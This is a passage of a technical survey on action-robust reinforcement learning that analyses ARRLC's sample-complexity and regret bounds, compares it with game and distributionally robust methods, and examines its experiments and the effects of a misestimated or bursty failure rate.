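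The count also explains the factor H³. A difference of ε in total reward comes from a difference of order ε/H in a probability, and detecting that smaller difference takes on the order of H²/ε² tests. The third factor of H is the number of possible moments. If each action has the same effects at every step, this third factor disappears, and the lower bound of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues drops to the order of SAH²/ε².

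These bounds are easy to misread because T counts episodes in some papers and steps in others. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the regret bound as √(H²SAT) for T steps, which equals √(SAH³K) for K episodes of H steps, since T = HK. Jin and colleagues also count steps, and when the regret of their Q-learning is written in episodes, it is higher than the bound of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues by a factor of √H. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, whose T counts episodes, write that the two match.

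### Does the bound hold at every failure probability?

The preprint bases its claim of optimality on the fact that the action-robust problem is the ordinary one at ρ = 0, so it must have the same lower bound. This is correct for an algorithm judged by its worst result over all values of ρ. But a designer fixes ρ before training, and the argument does not show whether a problem with ρ = 0.1 is as hard as one with ρ = 0.

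The regret bound for ARRLC is loose at ρ = 1. Every policy then has the same robust value, so regret is zero without any learning, but the bound still grows with √(SAH³K). Liu and colleagues mention no lower bound for a fixed ρ in the abstract of the journal version, and later papers don't seem to have supplied one.

The same distinction arises for uncertain transitions. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a lower bound for a class of processes whose uncertainty is at most a given size, so the class includes processes with little or no uncertainty. It contrasts this bound with another 2026 result, in which the size of the uncertainty is fixed and robust learning can take fewer samples than ordinary learning.

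#### Episodes of one step

The case H = 1 can be settled in a few lines. This derivation and the two that follow it are not in the preprint. If action a has mean reward R(a), the robust value of a policy π is

$$V^{\pi}=(1-\rho)\sum_a\pi(a)R(a)+\rho\min_bR(b).$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so it cancels when we compare π with the best one:

$$V^*-V^\pi=(1-\rho)\Big[\max_aR(a)-\sum_a\pi(a)R(a)\Big].$$

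A policy is therefore within ε of the best robust value exactly when its ordinary shortfall is at most ε/(1 − ρ). Finding the best of A actions to within a tolerance x takes of order A/x² trials, which gives

$$K\ \text{ of order }\ \frac{(1-\rho)^2A}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

This is 81% of the ordinary number at ρ = 0.1 and 25% at ρ = 0.5. When 1 − ρ ≤ ε, every policy is ε-optimal.

The calculation assumes that the learner can choose which action to execute in every episode. If failures also occur in training and always produce the same uninformative action, only a fraction 1 − ρ of the episodes is useful, and the number needed rises to the order of (1 − ρ)A/ε².

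#### Longer episodes

The hard process of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues doesn't carry over directly to longer episodes with failures. At ρ = 0.1, an agent that tries to wait for 30 steps executes all 30 intended actions only 4% of the time, so the secret combination would hardly affect the value of any policy.

This problem disappears if chance determines when the agent leaves the waiting state and which leaf it reaches, and each pair of step and leaf has its own good action. With about H/2 possible steps and about S leaves, the learner faces about SH/2 separate choices, and each episode gives it data on one of them. The good action raises the chance of reaching the good state by ε′, and the good state gives a reward of 1 per step over the last H/2 steps. A failure affects the outcome only at the step where the agent makes this choice, so a policy that is wrong everywhere loses (1 − ρ)ε′H/2.

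Now set ε′ = 4ε/((1 − ρ)H). A policy within ε of the best must then make the right choice in at least half of the cases. Each case takes of order A/ε′² episodes to settle, and together they require

$$K\ \text{ of order at least }\ SH\cdot\frac{A}{\varepsilon'^2},\quad\text{that is,}\quad\frac{(1-\rho)^2\,SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The same reasoning gives a lower bound on regret of order (1 − ρ)√(SAH³K). This bound holds even if the learner controls every action in training, since it can't control which case comes up. The tolerance must be small compared with (1 − ρ)H, so that ε′ remains a possible change in probability.

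This sketch supports the optimality claim for the failure probabilities that matter in practice. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, ARRLC's leading term exceeds the lower bound by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ)², which is 1.23 at ρ = 0.1. At ρ = 0.9 the factor is 100, and whether another algorithm could use fewer samples there is an open question.

#### The cost of a certificate

ARRLC also provides a certificate, and a useful one requires many samples at every ρ. With H = 1, the certificate must estimate (1 − ρ) max R + ρ min R to within ε. The learner must check that no action is much better than the best one it has found, which takes on the order of (1 − ρ)²A/ε² trials, and that no action is much worse than the worst one it has found, which takes on the order of ρ²A/ε². Since either ρ or 1 − ρ is at least one half, the larger of these two quantities is at least A/(4ε²).

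At ρ = 1 every policy is optimal, but estimating a policy's value still takes as many trials as ordinary learning. The proof for ARRLC bounds regret by the widths of the certificates, so it cannot give a bound that vanishes at ρ = 1.

### Why the adversary adds no order of cost

In the PR-MDP, only one player's action takes effect at each step, so ARRLC can pool the data from the learner and the adversary. The learner therefore needs a table of S × A entries per step rather than S × A × A, and the adversary's A actions don't multiply the learner's work by A.

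Algorithms for general zero-sum Markov games can also find the robust policy, but they don't exploit this structure. Nash-VI, the model-based method, has to learn about every pair of actions, and Liu and colleagues put it a factor of A above the lower bound. V-learning is decentralised, so each player learns from its own actions rather than from pairs. However, its proven sample complexity bound grows with H⁵, which they put a factor of H² above the lower bound.

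The table gives the leading terms for the 48-cell grid with ε = 1, without constants and logarithms.

| Method | Leading term | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| ARRLC | SAH³/ε² | 1.9 × 10⁸ |
| Nash-VI | SA²H³/ε² | 7.7 × 10⁸ |
| V-learning | SAH⁵/ε² | 1.9 × 10¹² |

The leading term alone greatly understates ARRLC's bound. The second term, S²AH³/ε, comes to 9.2 × 10⁹ episodes, 48 times ARRLC's leading term and 12 times that of Nash-VI. The table therefore doesn't establish that ARRLC learns faster than Nash-VI on this grid. A proper comparison would also need Nash-VI's lower-order terms, which Liu and colleagues leave out of the rate they quote. ARRLC's advantage over V-learning is more secure, since its bound is still about 200 times smaller with both terms included. AR-UCBH, the model-free algorithm, doesn't have this advantage because its leading term is the same as V-learning's.

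Both game rates are as quoted in the 2023 preprint, and newer game algorithms may have better ones. An ordinary decision process is a zero-sum game in which one player's actions have no effect, so the lower bound of SAH³/ε² also applies to game algorithms. A newer game algorithm could therefore match ARRLC's leading term but not improve on it, although its second term could be smaller.

### When nature can change the transitions

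Robustness can be far more expensive when the transition probabilities themselves are uncertain. In a contamination model, the next state follows the training distribution most of the time, but with a small probability nature sends the agent to any state it likes. Write σ for this probability, to keep it apart from the failure probability ρ. The version of Q-learning for this model described in *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the target

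$$r+\gamma\Big[(1-\sigma)\max_aQ(s',a)+\sigma\min_{s''}\max_aQ(s'',a)\Big].$$

It resembles the target of Q(κ), the robust TD method, but takes the minimum over every state in the table rather than over the actions available in s′. Nature can therefore put a robot in a pit from the other side of the grid, whereas an adversary that replaces actions can do so only from a neighbouring cell.

#### States that never appear in training

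Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that learning can be impossible when the learner interacts only with the training environment and an adversary may choose any transition distribution within total-variation distance σ of the training one.

Their example has episodes of three steps, a good state with a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state with no reward. In the bad state, one of two actions returns the agent to the good state with probability p and the other with a lower probability q. The agent starts in the good state and never leaves it during training, so it can't learn which action is better in the bad state. After deployment, nature moves the agent to the bad state with probability σ, and the agent has to guess which action to take.

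With p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the right action gives a robust value of 2.79 and the wrong one gives 2.71. Choosing between them at random with equal probability loses 0.04 per episode on average, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss in both versions of the problem. In at least one version, regret is therefore at least 40 after 1,000 episodes and 40,000 after a million. A longer version of the example raises the lower bound to the order of σHK, so the average shortfall per episode doesn't shrink as training continues. If training reaches the bad state with a tiny probability such as $2^{-H}$, the learner still needs exponentially many episodes to see it.

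The difficulty comes from how the learner gets its data. The problem becomes easy if the learner can query a simulator about the bad state directly, as much of the earlier theory assumed. Earlier online work on contamination models instead assumed exploratory policies, as He and colleagues note. A 2022 paper by Dong and colleagues claimed √K regret for online learning under total variation, but both Lu and colleagues and He and colleagues report errors in its proofs.

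Action failures do not create this problem, because the behaviour policy, including the worst replacements, is itself a policy that the learner can execute in the simulator. By injecting the same failures in training, the learner can reach any state that failures can lead to after deployment, with the same probability. ARRLC therefore needs no assumption about coverage.

Action robustness gives a narrower guarantee than robustness to changes in the transitions. In the example of Lu and colleagues, every action in the good state leads back to it, so action failures do no harm and the action-robust value is 3 at any ρ. If the real environment can move the agent to the bad state, neither that value nor the corresponding policy accounts for the danger. A designer who doubts the simulator's transitions can't correct for this by choosing a larger ρ.

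#### Assumptions that make learning possible

One way out is to assume that the worst state is worth nothing. If some state has a best robust value of zero, such as one in which a fallen robot can't get up, the learner knows the worst that nature can do without ever going there. Lu and colleagues show that the robust expectation is then 1 − σ times a worst case over distributions that give no next state more than 1/(1 − σ) times its training probability. Such distributions never lead to a state that is impossible in training. Under this assumption, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best in about

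$$\min\{H,\,1/\sigma\}\cdot\frac{SAH^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, up to constants and logarithms. For a problem of the grid's size with σ = 0.05 and ε = 1, this comes to 3.8 × 10⁷, one fifth of the number for ordinary learning.

Uncertainty reduces the number of samples needed here because it narrows the gap in value between good and bad states. Nature can send the agent to the worst state from anywhere, so the benefit of being in a better state lasts only until nature's next move, 1/σ steps later on average. The robust values of any two states therefore differ by at most 1/σ. A replaced action doesn't remove that benefit in this way, and the lower bound sketched above for a fixed ρ keeps its factor of H³.

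He and colleagues drop the assumption about the worst state and measure the difficulty directly. Their supremal visitation ratio measures the mismatch between how often states come up under the training dynamics and under the deployment dynamics. Their algorithm needs more episodes as this ratio grows, and they prove that no online algorithm can avoid this dependence. If the ratio has no upper limit, learning can become exponentially hard.

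The designer's choice of distance between distributions also matters. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) and χ² divergences are both infinite when the new distribution can reach a state that the old one can't, so they rule out impossible transitions, but they treat very rare ones differently. Suppose a disastrous state has probability $2^{-100}$ (about 8 × 10⁻³¹) under the training distribution. With a radius of 0.1, this probability can rise to 0.1 under total variation, to about 0.0016 under KL, and only to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ under χ².

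Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, analyse the χ² and KL sets without assuming that the worst state has value zero. They measure sample complexity in steps rather than episodes. For χ² they give matching upper and lower bounds of order H⁵(1 + σ)SA/ε². But the lower bound can't hold for σ close to zero, because the problem then reduces to ordinary non-robust RL, which existing algorithms solve in about H⁴SA/ε² steps.

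For KL, their upper bound is of order

$$\frac{H^5\,e^{2H^2}SA}{P^*_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $P^*_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability that the best robust policy encounters in training. The lower bound of Ghosh and colleagues lacks the exponential factor, which they describe as a gap in the dependence on H. For H = 100 this factor is about 10⁸⁶⁸⁶. They also write that KL sets are not affected by rarely visited states, but the division by $P^*_{\min}$ in both of their bounds suggests otherwise, as does the example with the disastrous state.

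#### Opponents and uncertain transitions together

With uncertain transitions, the table of action pairs may return. Lu and colleagues extend their method to games in which the agent faces an opponent as well as nature, again assuming a worthless worst state. If the players have A and B actions, the regret is of order

$$\min\{H,\,1/\sigma\}\,HS\sqrt{ABK}.$$

*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) proves that some dependence on the joint actions is unavoidable when learning such robust games online with long enough episodes, even when nature can't reach unseen states. ARRLC's saving in samples therefore comes from the action-robust model and doesn't extend to robust learning in general.

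#### Nature at work during training

All of these results assume that nature doesn't alter the training environment. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) studies the case where nature picks the transitions from the uncertainty set while the agent learns. If nature never sends the agent to a dangerous state, the agent loses nothing by not knowing how to act there, so the example of Lu and colleagues is no obstacle. For rewards scaled so that an episode is worth at most 1, the regret after K episodes is of order √(H²S³AK), whereas the best earlier bound grew as K^(2/3). This regret counts rewards that the agent misses while learning, so low regret doesn't guarantee that the final policy will perform well under a disturbance that didn't occur in training.

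## What the experiments measured and how to set the failure rate

The constants in the bounds are too large for the bounds to predict how ARRLC behaves on a given problem. Liu and colleagues tested it on two small tasks with episodes of H = 100 steps. The first is Cliff Walking, described earlier, on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns with the start in the bottom left corner, the goal in the bottom right and the cliff between them. A move gives −1 and a fall gives −100. The second is Inverted Pendulum, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. Every step with the pole inside a certain angle gives +1, so a perfect episode scores 100.

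Liu and colleagues trained ARRLC with ρ = 0.2 in a simulator that had no failures of its own. In testing, they replaced each of the learned policy's actions with a probability p of 0.1 or 0.2. The replacement was either a random action or a fixed one, which was a step down on the grid and a 0.5 N push to the left on the cart. They averaged each result over 100 episodes.

### Results against a learner that ignores failures

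ARRLC earned much more total reward than ORLC, the algorithm it builds on, which is designed for ordinary problems. Liu and colleagues plot the results without giving numerical values, but a short calculation for Cliff Walking shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a failure always moves the agent one step down, and that the agent crosses in one of the three rows above the cliff and climbs back whenever a failure pushes it below that row.

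| Row in which the agent crosses | Moves if nothing fails | Chance of a fall at p = 0.1 | Chance of a fall at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the cliff | 13 | 65% | 89% |
| Middle | 15 | 10% | 39% |
| Top | 17 | 1.2% | 11% |

A learner that does not account for failures chooses the 13-move route. A robust learner takes four more moves but avoids most of the falls, each of which carries a penalty of 100, so in this task caution loses very little reward compared with what it saves. The comparison also has no test at p = 0, where the extra moves would only reduce the return.

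The case with p = 0.1 is a weak test of how misjudging the failure probability affects the agent. Of the three routes, the top row is best for any failure probability above roughly 0.05, so an agent trained at 0.1 would take much the same route as one trained at 0.2.

#### How close the test adversaries come to the worst case

A random replacement action is "down" only a quarter of the time, so at p = 0.2 an agent next to the cliff falls with probability 0.05 per step, compared with 0.2 under the fixed adversary.

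The fixed adversary isn't the worst case either. In the start cell, its step down runs into the edge of the grid and does nothing, while a step to the right goes over the cliff. At ρ = 0.2, an adversary that steps right there causes 0.25 falls on average before the agent leaves the cell, which lowers the return by about 25 points on any route. In the last column, the fixed adversary's step down takes the agent closer to the goal. On the cart, its constant push to the left helps whenever the pole leans left, because it moves the cart back under the pole.

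These tests show that ARRLC's policy performs better than ORLC's under some plausible failures, but they don't measure its robust value, which the theory's guarantee covers.

### Tests against learned adversaries

In the abstract of the journal version, Liu and colleagues claim faster convergence than "the other action robust RL algorithms". Liu reports such a comparison in his dissertation of the same year. The baselines are PR-PI, the policy iteration method of Tessler and colleagues, and robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a 2017 method of Pinto and colleagues that also trains an agent against an adversary. Liu implements both with Q-learning. In his versions, RARL switches between updating the agent and the adversary every 25 episodes, whereas PR-PI switches only when the current policy has converged.

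ARRLC learned faster in all eight combinations of ρ and p that Liu tried. ρ and p were equal in five of the combinations, with values from 0.1 to 0.5, and differed by 0.1 in the other three.

Liu acknowledges that there may be stronger adversaries than the fixed and random ones, so he also tested each agent against the adversaries that all three methods had learned, with p = ρ = 0.2. ARRLC had trained for 2,000 episodes and the other two methods for 30,000. The table gives the average returns. He doesn't name the task, but it is presumably Inverted Pendulum, the only one with positive returns.

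| | ARRLC's adversary | RARL's adversary | PR-PI's adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARRLC's agent | 72.5 | 81.7 | 89.8 |
| RARL's agent | 49.9 | 72.2 | 70.6 |
| PR-PI's agent | 52.8 | 63.8 | 86.6 |

ARRLC's agent does best against every adversary, and ARRLC's adversary does the most harm to every agent. These results are the best evidence for the algorithm because they come closest to a worst-case test. The 72.5 in the first cell is the lowest figure in its row and the highest in its column, as it would be if the two ARRLC policies were an equilibrium of the game. Checking this properly would require training a new adversary against ARRLC's agent and a new agent against ARRLC's adversary.

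The table also shows that judging an agent by its own adversary can be very misleading. PR-PI's agent scores only 52.8 against ARRLC's adversary, so its robust value can't be much higher than that. Yet when each agent faces its own adversary, PR-PI scores highest, with 86.6 compared with 72.5 for ARRLC. PR-PI's adversary had apparently not learned to do much damage even after 30,000 episodes.

Liu gives no measure of spread. Returns lie between 0 and 100, so the standard error is at most 5 for an average of 100 episodes and at most about 7 for the difference between two such averages. The gap between 89.8 and 86.6 could therefore be due to chance. The gap of about 20 between 72.5 and 52.8 is unlikely to come from random variation in the test episodes alone, but we can't tell how much the results would vary if the agents were trained again.

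### Fewer episodes or less computing

Liu and colleagues also compared ARRLC with robust TD, Klima and colleagues' method, and found that ARRLC converged in fewer episodes. They plotted returns against the number of episodes on a logarithmic scale. Episodes are the right unit if simulation is slow or needs a lot of computing power, but in these two tasks the learner's calculations may take most of the time.

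Once ARRLC has tried every combination of state, action and step on the Cliff Walking grid, its replanning computes a sum of up to 48 terms for each of the 19,200 combinations, or about 920,000 terms per episode. Robust TD makes at most 100 updates per episode, each of which finds the largest and smallest of four numbers, so it could run roughly a thousand episodes with the same number of operations. Every move on this grid leads to a single cell, so a program that skips next states it has never observed would reduce ARRLC's work to about 19,200 terms per episode, still more than 20 times the work of robust TD.

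The preprint reports that ARRLC takes roughly 22 seconds to train for 100 episodes on Inverted Pendulum, but it gives no times for robust TD. At that speed, the 2,000 episodes in the dissertation take about seven minutes. The 30,000 episodes of RARL and PR-PI would take less time if each episode took under 15 milliseconds.

The grid's deterministic moves also favour ARRLC. A model-based learner can predict exactly where an action leads after trying it once, while robust TD may need many visits to pass the same information back through its table. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether ARRLC learns faster because of its bonuses or because it stores transitions. Two more baselines could separate these causes: robust TD that replays stored transitions, and a learner that plans with the robust Bellman equation but explores at random. Liu's tests also leave out AR-UCBH, which would have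 been informative because it has bonuses but no model.

#### Settings the comparison depends on

Several important settings are missing from the descriptions of the experiments.

ARRLC needs finitely many states and actions, but the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed are all continuous. Dividing each into ten intervals and allowing five forces would give five million combinations of state, action and step over 100 steps, while 2,000 episodes provide at most 200,000 visits. The actual division must have been much coarser, or the agent must have stayed within a small part of the state space. With a coarse division, two positions in the same interval can lead to different next states, so the process is no longer exactly Markov and the guarantees don't strictly apply. We also don't know whether every method used the same division.

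The experiments must have used a much smaller bonus than the published one, which stays above 500 throughout a run of 2,000 episodes even though no return can exceed 100. They therefore tested a version of ARRLC without its guarantee. The size of the reduction matters because tuning it on the test task would give ARRLC an advantage over an untuned competitor.

Cliff Walking also requires rescaling, since the theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1. If a fall becomes 0 and a move 0.99, each step after reaching the goal has to count as 1, or the agent would earn more by avoiding the goal. The 13-move and 17-move routes then differ by 0.04 in a total of up to 100. With a tolerance of 0.04, the leading term of the sample complexity alone is about 10¹¹ episodes, so the theorem can't explain how fast the agent learned in the experiment.

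The learning rate and amount of exploration used for robust TD are not reported. Both can change its speed by orders of magnitude, so a slow result could partly reflect poor settings. A fair comparison would give each method the same number of tuning runs and report both the number of episodes and the computing time.

### When the true failure probability differs from ρ

Liu and colleagues assume that the designer knows ρ, but in practice the designer can only estimate it. Two short derivations, not in the preprint, show what a guarantee still ensures when the estimate is wrong.

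Let ρ₀ be the true failure probability, and suppose first that it is at most ρ. The earlier example with rates of 0.05 and 0.1 showed that the uncertainty set grows with ρ. In general, for any replacement rule π′,

$$(1-\rho_0)\,\pi+\rho_0\,\pi'=(1-\rho)\,\pi+\rho\Big[\Big(1-\frac{\rho_0}{\rho}\Big)\pi+\frac{\rho_0}{\rho}\,\pi'\Big].$$

The adversary at rate ρ can choose the policy in square brackets, which gives

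$$\underline V_1(s_1)\ \le\ V_1^{\pi,\rho}(s_1)\ \le\ V_1^{\pi,\rho_0}(s_1).$$

The second superscript is the failure probability. Only the lower end of a certificate carries over to a smaller failure rate ρ₀, because the best robust value at ρ₀ may be above the upper end.

The uncertainty set limits failures separately in each state and at each step, so the same argument works when the failure probability varies. Suppose a robot's wheels slip with probability 0.15 on wet floors and 0.02 on dry ones. A certificate computed at ρ = 0.15 holds on both. If the robot spends a tenth of its time on wet floors, its average failure rate is 0.033, but a certificate computed at that rate would provide no guarantee. The designer therefore needs the failure rate in the worst conditions, which is harder to measure than the average.

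#### How much an error of size d can matter

Now let the assumed and true probabilities differ by d in either direction. For a fixed policy, write $\Delta_h$ for the largest difference between its two robust values in any state at step h. By the robust Bellman equation, the change in ρ has two effects:

- It moves a weight of d between the average Q-value of the agent's choices and the lowest Q-value. These differ by at most H − h + 1.
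- It changes the Q-values themselves by at most $\Delta_{h+1}$. Neither an average nor a minimum can make this difference larger.

Together these give

$$\Delta_h\le d\,(H-h+1)+\Delta_{h+1},\qquad \Delta_{H+1}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_1\le d\sum_{h=1}^{H}(H-h+1)=\frac{d\,H(H+1)}{2}.$$

With 100 steps, an error of 0.001 in the failure rate ρ changes a policy's robust value by at most 5.05. A certificate of 37 for ρ = 0.05 therefore still guarantees about 31.9 if the true rate is 0.051. An error of 0.02 gives a bound of 101, which is useless because no return can exceed 100. The bound is also useless for the errors of 0.1 in Liu's tests, so only the experiments are informative there.

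The bound is nearly exact for very fragile tasks. Suppose each step earns 1 only if nothing has failed so far. Raising the failure probability from 0 to 0.001 then lowers the value by 4.9, close to the bound of 5.05.

Most tasks are less sensitive to this error. If a replaced action never lowers the expected reward by more than g, the same recursion gives a bound of dgH. For a controller that loses at most 2 points to any one push, an error of 0.1 in ρ changes the value by no more than 20. In the earlier example with a short and a long route, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the value of the short route by 0.189, while the general bound is 0.6.

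The bound also implies that a policy chosen with the wrong ρ earns at most dH(H + 1)/2 less than the best policy at the true rate. If the assumed rate is too high, the chosen policy earns at least the best robust value computed at the assumed rate, which is at most dH(H + 1)/2 below the best value at the true rate. If the assumed rate is too low, the best value at the true rate is no higher than the computed value, and the chosen policy earns at most dH(H + 1)/2 less than the computed value.

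For long episodes, the designer may need a precise estimate of the failure rate. If failures are independent, measuring a rate near 0.05 to within 0.001 with 95% confidence requires comparing the commanded and executed actions over about 180,000 steps, or 1,800 episodes of 100 steps each.

### The cost of setting ρ too high

Choosing a large ρ for safety keeps the lower end of a certificate valid at smaller failure rates, but it can reduce the reward. In Cliff Walking it adds four moves, and in other tasks it can lose nearly all of the reward. Suppose a robot can stop and collect a reward of 1, or start a job of 20 steps that gives a reward of 10 if no step fails and nothing otherwise. Ignoring failures at the choice itself, the job's expected reward is 10 × 0.98²⁰ = 6.7 when the true failure probability is 0.02. A robot that assumes a probability of 0.12 calculates an expected reward of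 0.8, so it stops and collects 1.

The guarantee only limits the loss to at most dH(H + 1)/2, which is 21 when H = 20 and d = 0.1. A choice can therefore be within this limit and still be very poor.

A large ρ also changes the training data. At ρ = 0.2, the agent carries out 17 intended moves in a row only about 2% of the time, compared with 42% at ρ = 0.05. It therefore gets little data on states it can reach only after a long run without failures, although these states matter more if the true failure rate is low. Liu, Kuang and Wang also warn that excessive disturbance can destabilise training with neural networks.

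A designer can first set ρ to the highest failure rate that is plausible given measurements in the worst conditions, then repeat ARRLC's planning step on the same data for several smaller values. If the policy stays the same over the whole plausible range, as the route through the top row does above 0.05, a more precise estimate is unnecessary. If the policy changes, the designer can test each one in the simulator with and without failures to see how much the extra caution reduces the reward.

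### Failures that come in bursts

Setting ρ to the correct long-run failure rate isn't enough when failures come in runs, as when a motor jams or a patient stops taking a drug for a week. In the model, the agent's action goes through with probability at least 1 − ρ at every step, whatever happened before, but during a jam that probability may be close to zero.

Suppose a robot in Cliff Walking fails on 5% of steps in the long run, and a failure always moves it down. If failures are independent and the robot crosses in the top row, it falls in about 0.14% of crossings, because it can nearly always climb back after a single push. Now suppose failures come in jams of ten steps, and a jam begins with probability 1/190 at each step on which the motor works. The long-run rate is still 5%, but any jam that starts above the cliff pushes the robot over the edge within three steps. It now falls in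 about 5.1% of crossings, 37 times as often.

The robust value at ρ = 0.05 is therefore no longer a lower bound on the robot's return. An adversary with memory can't do more harm than one without it, but that result covers only which action replaces the agent's, while a jam changes when the replacements happen. To cover the jam, a single ρ would have to be 1, the failure probability in the middle of it. At ρ = 1 the agent's choices have no effect, so the model can't help to choose a policy.

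*Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control* (2024) makes a similar point about control systems in general, such as supply chains. It notes that designers often assume independent and identically distributed inputs to make the problem tractable, and that the learned policies can then be fragile if the inputs depend on one another.

If the agent can tell when the motor is jammed, the designer can include the jam in the state. The failure probability is then 1/190 in states where the motor works and 1 in states where it is jammed, and the robust Bellman equation holds with a separate ρ for each state. The simulator must also produce the jams, and if their length is fixed, the state must also include how many steps of the jam remain. For jams of ten steps, this turns 48 cells into 528 states.

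If the agent can't detect the jam, the state it observes no longer contains everything that determines what happens next, so the backward calculation doesn't apply. The designer can still run the policy in a simulator with jams of various lengths and measure how much reward it loses. Jams also make the failure rate harder to estimate. If each jam lasts ten steps, the designer needs roughly ten times as many observations for the same precision, because a jam provides little more information than a single independent failure.
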